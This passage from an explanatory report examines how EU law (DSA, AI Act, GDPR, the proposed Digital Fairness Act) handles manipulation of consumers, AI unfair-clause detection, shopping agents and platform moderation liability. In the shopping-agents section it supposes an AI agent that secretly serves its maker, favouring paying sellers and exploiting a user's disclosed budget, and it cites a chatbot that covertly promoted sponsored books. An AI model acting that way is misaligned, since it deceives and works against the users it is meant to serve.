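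The newer prohibitions are firmer but have large exceptions. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids platforms from deceiving or manipulating users through interface design. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that users took to mean an account was verified. However, Article 25 does not apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR already covers, which excludes much of what happens between traders and consumers. Article 28(2) bans profile-based advertising to users whom a platform knows with reasonable certainty to be minors. Neither article applies to a shop's own website or a betting company's emails, because these are not platforms.

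Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and systems that distort behaviour by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban covers systems that have this effect even if they were not built for that purpose, so it can apply to what Sartor calls "amoral" systems, which learn to exploit weaknesses nobody told them to look for. But it applies only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely, so it might cover a system that pushes an addicted gambler to keep betting but would not cover one that steers someone to a different novel.

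Sartor also wondered whether traders should be allowed to infer personality or emotional weaknesses, even with consent. The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety uses, but does not ban it in shops.

Recommendation e concerns decisions already made against consumers. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Where it permits them, it generally gives people the right to contest them and to have a human intervene. Sartor asked whether these protections cover someone refused a loan, shut out of a social network or given persistently worse service.

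The Court has since settled part of this. In December 2023 it held that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA is an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Otherwise, the agency could have said that the lender made the decision, and the lender could have said that it only followed the score. In a second case, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian consumer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held in February 2025 that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a formula alone is not enough.

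It is less clear whether Article 22 covers persistently worse treatment by an algorithm. The EDPB now accepts that showing someone particular content through a recommender system may count as a decision under that article, especially when the consequences for that person can be serious. This does not necessarily mean that consumers can contest ordinary advertisements.

Recommendation g is based on the imbalance between one consumer and a company with vast data. Individuals rarely know enough to sue or lose enough to make it worthwhile, so Sartor wanted companies to assess risks in advance and consumer organisations to bring collective actions. The proposal for collective actions has largely become law. Since June 2023, the Representative Actions Directive has required every member state to let approved organisations seek court orders and compensation, including for breaches of the GDPR. The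 Irish law firm A&L Goodbody reports that class actions are increasing across the EU. On advance risk assessment, the EDPB considers a GDPR impact assessment likely to be mandatory wherever a very large platform has identified systemic risks under the Digital Services Act.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would fill some of the gaps left by rules that apply only to platforms. As the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive predates the data and attention economy. The proposal would move the directive's substance into a regulation, which would apply directly and so replace 27 sets of national rules. A regulation would also let the Commission enforce the rules itself in some cases. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions.

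Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Article 10 covers every trader with an online interface and closes the gap left by Article 25's exceptions. An annex lists dark patterns that would always be unlawful, and the Commission could add more without a new law. According to Domínguez de Olazábal's *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), the annex lists ten, including fake notifications, repeated requests to reverse a decision and needlessly complicated ways to refuse. These rules come close to the ban on "design tricks" in recommendation a.

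Article 12 would extend the Digital Services Act's two advertising bans, on using sensitive data and on profiling minors, to traders the Act does not cover. The option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment was broader and would have banned any personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. Article 12 does not contain that ban, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out. Under the article as drafted, a betting company could not target a problem gambler using a profile that counts as health data. If it used only a record of frequent bets, the case would probably depend on the older and vaguer rules about aggressive practices.

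Article 13 would ban profile-based prices set "in a manner that is reasonably likely to cause harm", but only if the trader is reasonably sure that it is dealing with a minor or a vulnerable person. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. The article would not protect most adults, including one who overpays because of a simple mistake about the product, the case that particularly worried Sartor. A trader may also be able to say that it did not know a customer was vulnerable, because a pricing system can identify customers who accept higher prices without labelling any of them as vulnerable.

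Commentators also disagree about who counts as vulnerable. Alongside disability, age and credulity, the proposal recognises misfortunes or circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcomed the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the digital rights network EDRi, objected that "being vulnerable is no longer enough". She noted that exhaustion or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure. A tired or lonely shopper's circumstances might well not be grave enough to qualify.

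More broadly, she objects that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves. For addictive features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, Article 17 mostly requires a way to turn them off. The Commission had considered switching these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. In its consultation, 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred that consumers opt in. Articles on the German site netzpolitik.org have been harsher. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, accused the Commission of being too soft on addictive design and personalised advertising, and Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance*, wrote that consumers remain unprotected against tracking and the trade in data.

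The European consumer organisation BEUC had also wanted more. Its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) called for no personalisation by default, a ban on any personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities, and limits on profile-based prices for everyone. BEUC still backed the proposal the day before its publication, in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), because it expected clearer rules.

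Business groups mostly doubted the need for a new law. Peters (2026), writing for the technology industry association CCIA, wanted stronger enforcement of existing rules instead (*Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns*). CIPL (2026), a think tank on data policy, warned that rules built on categories of vulnerability would overlap with the GDPR and the Digital Services Act. The rules do overlap for platforms, so Article 12 exempts those that the Digital Services Act already covers, but that act does not bind other traders.

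In a joint letter published by DIGITALEUROPE (2026), industry groups argued that the evidence was too weak. They cited an October 2024 opinion from the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which concerned the Commission's review of existing consumer law and came two years before the proposal. Their objection is strongest on personalised pricing, because there is still little proof that sellers personalise prices. It is much weaker on dark patterns, which existing law often already forbids but has not stopped from spreading, as Domínguez de Olazábal observed.

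## What did the studies propose on AI tools for consumers and on AI moderation by platforms?

The last five recommendations of the 2020 study call for more use of AI. Sartor wanted consumers and their organisations to have their own AI tools (recommendation h) and platforms of every size to use AI to find unlawful posts (k and l). Recommendations i and j concern when a platform should be held responsible for what its users do. All five require the law to settle who may use AI and who is responsible for the results.

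### Consumer groups with their own AI

Sartor based his case for consumer tools on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's idea that the "countervailing power" of one group can check the power of another. He noted that workers' movements and consumer organisations had limited the excesses of industrial markets when regulation was not enough, and he expected similar opposition to be necessary against companies that use AI. Consumer groups need AI too, because they cannot read contracts and advertisements by hand fast enough to keep up with companies that automate writing and testing them.

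Ad blockers and spam filters were early examples of AI tools for consumers. Sartor also imagined programs that would summarise privacy policies, spot needless data collection, detect discrimination in lending and group similar complaints into one case. He suggested that public institutions finance such projects, and hoped the tools would help people complain through the EU's online dispute resolution platform, which the EU closed in July 2025 because few people used it.

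His main example was CLAUDETTE, a program he helped to develop. Under a 1993 EU directive, a contract term that the consumer had no chance to negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Consumer organisations and authorities can challenge such terms without waiting for an individual to sue, but they must first find them. The program only finds suspicious clauses. In *CLAUDETTE*, Lippi, Palka and colleagues (2018) describe this as the second of four steps, after collecting contracts and before judging whether the clauses are unfair and bringing the case.

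The researchers started with the terms of service of 50 online platforms, including Facebook, Dropbox and Spotify. They marked eight kinds of clause, such as those that limit the company's liability or let it change the contract on its own, and graded each one as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair. Of the 12,011 sentences in these terms, 1,032 were at least potentially unfair.

Lippi and colleagues then trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Most relied on the words and short phrases in a sentence, such as "sole discretion" and "any time", which were strong signs of an unfair clause. The best version combined five classifiers and flagged a sentence when at least three of them agreed. They tested it on each contract after training it on the others. It found 79.8% of the potentially unfair sentences (its recall), and 82.8% of its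 flags were correct (its precision). An average contract in the collection has about 21 such sentences, so the program would find 16 or 17 of them and raise three or four false alarms.

The collection has since grown to 142 contracts and nine kinds of clause. In *Is It Worth Using LLMs for Unfair Clause Detection* (2025), Panarelli, Galassi and colleagues, including Sartor, used it to compare small models trained on the labels with general language models given only instructions and sometimes a few examples. The best trained model scored 0.78 and the best general model 0.72 on a measure that combines precision and recall, averaged across categories. The trained models were also about a thousand times faster. But the team tested only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

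In *Text to Trust*, Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues (2025) tested commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, on the original CLAUDETTE data. Without special training, these models found about 90% of the unfair clauses, but only 29% to 43% of the clauses they flagged were unfair. BERT, a small model trained for the task, found 89% of the unfair clauses, and 89% of its flags were correct. The comparison favors BERT, because its figures imply a test with equal numbers of fair and unfair clauses, whereas the commercial models were tested on the natural mix of about one unfair clause in nine. At that mix, BERT's error rates would make only about 50% of its flags correct. The 2018 program, which was tested on something close to the natural mix, therefore still looks better at avoiding false alarms.

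Löffler, Rey Pizarro and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test on 100 Chilean contracts in *Retrieval-Augmented Detection of Potentially Abusive Clauses in Chilean Terms of Service*. They found that small trained models were again slightly better than a language model at detecting suspicious clauses. The best detection score was 0.83 for clauses that break an explicit rule but only 0.72 for those whose fairness depends on good faith and context, which the team's legal experts also considered the most open to interpretation. For the harder task of naming the legal problem, the researchers gave language models the most similar clauses from a labelled collection. GPT 5.2 scored highest at 0.61, but Qwen3 14b, an open model small enough to run on a consumer's own computer, did about as well at 0.60. The researchers built the system into a browser extension that shows each suspicious clause with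 the law that may apply.

None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, so current tools can probably do better, but accuracy may not be the main obstacle. A consumer who learns that a clause is unfair can usually only accept the contract or go elsewhere, whereas an authority can order the company to remove the clause and, since a 2019 reform, may be able to fine it. According to Panarelli and colleagues, virtually all popular platforms still use terms that directly violate EU rules, and consumer agencies are short of staff. CLAUDETTE is therefore likely to be most useful to the organisations that Sartor had in mind. *AI in search of unfairness* (2022), for example, uses the CLAUDETTE data to map companies' terms across digital markets.

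### Shopping agents

In the briefing, Sartor predicted a market of "algorithmic consumers", software agents that would negotiate, form coalitions and decide what to buy. He also proposed a "consumer digital assistant" that would prevent excessive data collection and protect its user from manipulation and fraud. AI agents can now search a shop and place an order, which fulfils part of the prediction, but they do not necessarily protect their users.

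Recommendation h would also stop companies from blocking "legitimate tools for the exercise of consumer rights". Its effect would depend heavily on which tools count as legitimate, which companies may dispute. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an American AI company whose agent shops on Amazon for its users, accusing it of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. In March 2026, a judge temporarily barred the agent from the site.

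The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban in August. The judges held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). They thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under computer hacking laws, and wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place in September.

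The decision favours consumers' agents, but it is preliminary and concerns American law. It also gives them less than recommendation h might, because refusing to treat an agent's visits as hacking does not require Amazon to serve the agent. Amazon could still try to block it by technical means.

It is unclear whether Sartor would have required more. In his summary, recommendation h protects tools for exercising consumer rights in general, but his explanation mentions only anti-tracking tools, and only where the consumer has a right not to be tracked. Article 21(5) of the GDPR already lets people object to the use of their data "by automated means", though it does not say that a website must admit visitors whose software objects for them. EU law does not, however, expressly give consumers a right to buy through an agent. The proposed Digital Fairness Act includes rules on AI agents that act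 on people's behalf, and Domínguez de Olazábal listed them among the provisions that deserve their own analysis.

A serious objection to relying on agents at all is that an agent may serve the company that makes it. It could favour sellers who pay a commission, and a user who tells it their budget has revealed roughly the most they would pay. Users might not notice any bias, just as few people in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues reported bias in a chatbot that promoted sponsored books. Users must also accept the agent's own terms. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) examines the terms of six generative AI services under EU law, much as CLAUDETTE examines those of other platforms.

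Sartor did not discuss this conflict of interest directly, but two of his ideas would reduce it. One is public funding, which would let developers build tools without depending on sellers. The other, from research he cited, is "algorithmic guardians" that stay completely under their user's control. The Chilean extension comes close to this, since it can check a contract without sending it to an outside company. A shopping agent is harder to isolate this way because it has to deal with sellers.

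### Platforms' liability for their users

Other users also harm consumers, for example by selling counterfeit goods or making false accusations. Article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive exempted hosting services from liability for users' content unless they knew it was illegal and did not remove it promptly. In claims for damages, awareness of facts that made the illegality apparent counted as knowledge. Article 15 prohibited member states from imposing a general duty to monitor users' content or to search actively for illegal activity.

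Sartor thought some of the reasons for this protection had weakened since 2000, because start-ups had become very rich companies and AI had made checking cheaper. But platforms might still remove lawful posts out of caution, and he expected small platforms to be the most cautious. A large platform can afford to defend a borderline post in court, and if it wins, the ruling protects many similar posts.

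Recommendation i, like Sartor's 2017 paper, would extend the liability exemption to "active" providers, although some courts had reserved it for passive ones. The study mentions only national courts, but the EU Court of Justice held in 2011, in *L'Oréal v eBay*, that a marketplace can lose the exemption by promoting sellers' offers. Most large platforms now rank and recommend content, so strictly limiting the exemption to passive providers would leave few of them protected. It could also discourage moderation, since a platform that checks its users' posts looks more active than one that ignores them.

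The Digital Services Act partly adopts Sartor's position. Article 6 repeats the old exemption almost word for word, and Article 7 adds that a platform does not lose it merely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and with care. According to the recitals, a platform does not have specific knowledge of illegal posts merely because it automatically indexes or recommends posts. But the recitals still deny protection to a provider whose active role gives it knowledge or control, so the distinction between active and passive providers, which Sartor wanted to abolish, remains. Under Article 6(3), a marketplace cannot rely on the exemption against consumer law claims if it led buyers to believe that it was the seller or that it controlled the seller.

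### A duty to use good AI

Recommendation j makes the exemption depend on reasonable care, which may require effective AI. Sartor named four factors for judging this:

- how likely the unlawful behaviour is without the precaution, and how much damage it may cause
- which technologies are available
- whether the provider can afford the precaution, given its business model and the benefits it brings to society
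- how the precaution would affect users' rights and interests, and social values

Sartor considers a precaution proportionate if it does not cause more harm than it prevents. Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 1,000 are illegal hate speech, and a filter catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the lawful posts. If the platform deletes everything the filter flags, it removes 900 illegal posts and about 20,000 lawful ones. A filter that recognises exact copies of films might wrongly flag only one lawful post in 10,000, or about 100. The four factors would weigh against automatic deletion by the hate speech filter, but could support it for the film filter. The hate speech filter is still useful if it only selects posts for human moderators, who then have about 21,000 to read instead of a million.

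Recommendation k divides moderation between people and software. Sartor described AI systems as statistical machines that treat new cases like similar old ones, and so may miss what separates satire from an insult, or a video documenting an atrocity from terrorist propaganda. In such cases he wanted a person to decide before the platform removes anything. He accepted automatic removal where the software is accurate enough, and thought it more accurate for copyright than for hate speech or defamation. Language models have improved greatly since 2020, so that gap may have narrowed. But he also based the right to appeal to a human on respect for users' dignity and autonomy, which doesn't depend on how often the software makes mistakes.

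Copyright is not always simple either, since a parody or a lesson may lawfully use part of a film. In April 2022, ruling on a challenge by Poland to the EU's 2019 copyright directive, the Court of Justice held that a filter that cannot adequately tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones is incompatible with freedom of expression. (The rule in dispute is Article 17 of that directive, which the study cites as Article 11.)

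The Digital Services Act requires human involvement later than Sartor wanted. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain free of charge about a platform's decision to remove or keep content, and the platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means. A platform can still delete a joke automatically, with human involvement required only if the user complains. Users also need to know the reasons for the decision they are contesting. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) cites a study in which Eßer and Spanakis matched 100 of TikTok's explanations for its moderation decisions to the platform's terms. They concluded that both the explanations and the terms were frequently broad, and that many were catch-all phrases.

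Article 19 exempts small companies from running such a complaint system, which spares them the cost but leaves their users without this right. In recommendation l, Sartor proposed helping small platforms moderate well by encouraging outside firms to offer moderation and companies to share software and training data. The Digital Services Act does not require such sharing, but some has happened voluntarily. In February 2025, for example, companies including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox backed ROOST, a non-profit organisation that provides free safety tools.

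### Does the duty of care amount to general monitoring?

A platform that must use effective AI to find illegal posts will probably have to scan all of them, which looks like the general monitoring that Article 15 prohibited. Sartor argued that whether a duty is "general" should depend on how much content it covers, but also on whether the available technology lets the platform carry it out at a reasonable cost and how it affects users' rights. He took up the issue after a 2019 case about insults to the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek on Facebook. The Court of Justice had allowed national courts to order the removal of posts identical or equivalent to an unlawful one, provided that Facebook could find them with automated tools and did not have to judge each one independently.

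Recital 48 of the directive gives the reply some support, because it lets member states require hosts to take reasonable care to detect certain types of illegal activity. But the reply departs far from the ordinary meaning of "general". A filter that reads every post is still general even if it costs little to run, and on this reading the prohibition would cover less each time the software improved. The third and fourth factors protect users better than the definition does, because a court could find a cheap filter disproportionate if it removed too much lawful speech.

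EU lawmakers did not adopt this reading. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act keeps the prohibition in nearly the same terms, and the act separates platforms' duties of care from their liability. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content, and the Commission can fine them for failing to do so. But a platform that breaches these duties does not automatically lose its exemption from liability when a victim sues. Recommendation j would have linked the two by giving victims a claim for such breaches, which they must otherwise base on another law.

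In December 2025 the Court of Justice found one in the GDPR. In 2018 an unknown person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian site owned by Russmedia. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it. Under the e-Commerce Directive, such a quick response would normally have protected Russmedia from liability.

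The Court held that the operator of an online marketplace shares responsibility under the GDPR for personal data in its users' advertisements, and cannot use the hosting exemption to avoid it. Before publication, the operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, the operator must refuse to publish unless the advertiser can show that the person explicitly consented or that another exception applies. It must also take security measures to hinder other sites from copying the advertisements. The Court added that complying with the GDPR in this way does not count as general monitoring.

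The result resembles recommendation j, since a platform may be liable for failing to prevent harm that it did not know about. Sartor's four factors would probably have led to a similar outcome here, because the harm was serious and software can easily recognise an advertisement for sexual services. But the Court's rule is stricter than his. A marketplace must check for sensitive data before publication, whereas he would have let a court consider whether the marketplace could afford the check and how it would burden other users, including those with good reasons to advertise anonymously. The Digital Services Act does not affect data protection law, so the same reasoning probably applies under it. It is less certain whether the ruling extends to social networks, which would have to check far more posts, on far more subjects, than a classified advertising site.
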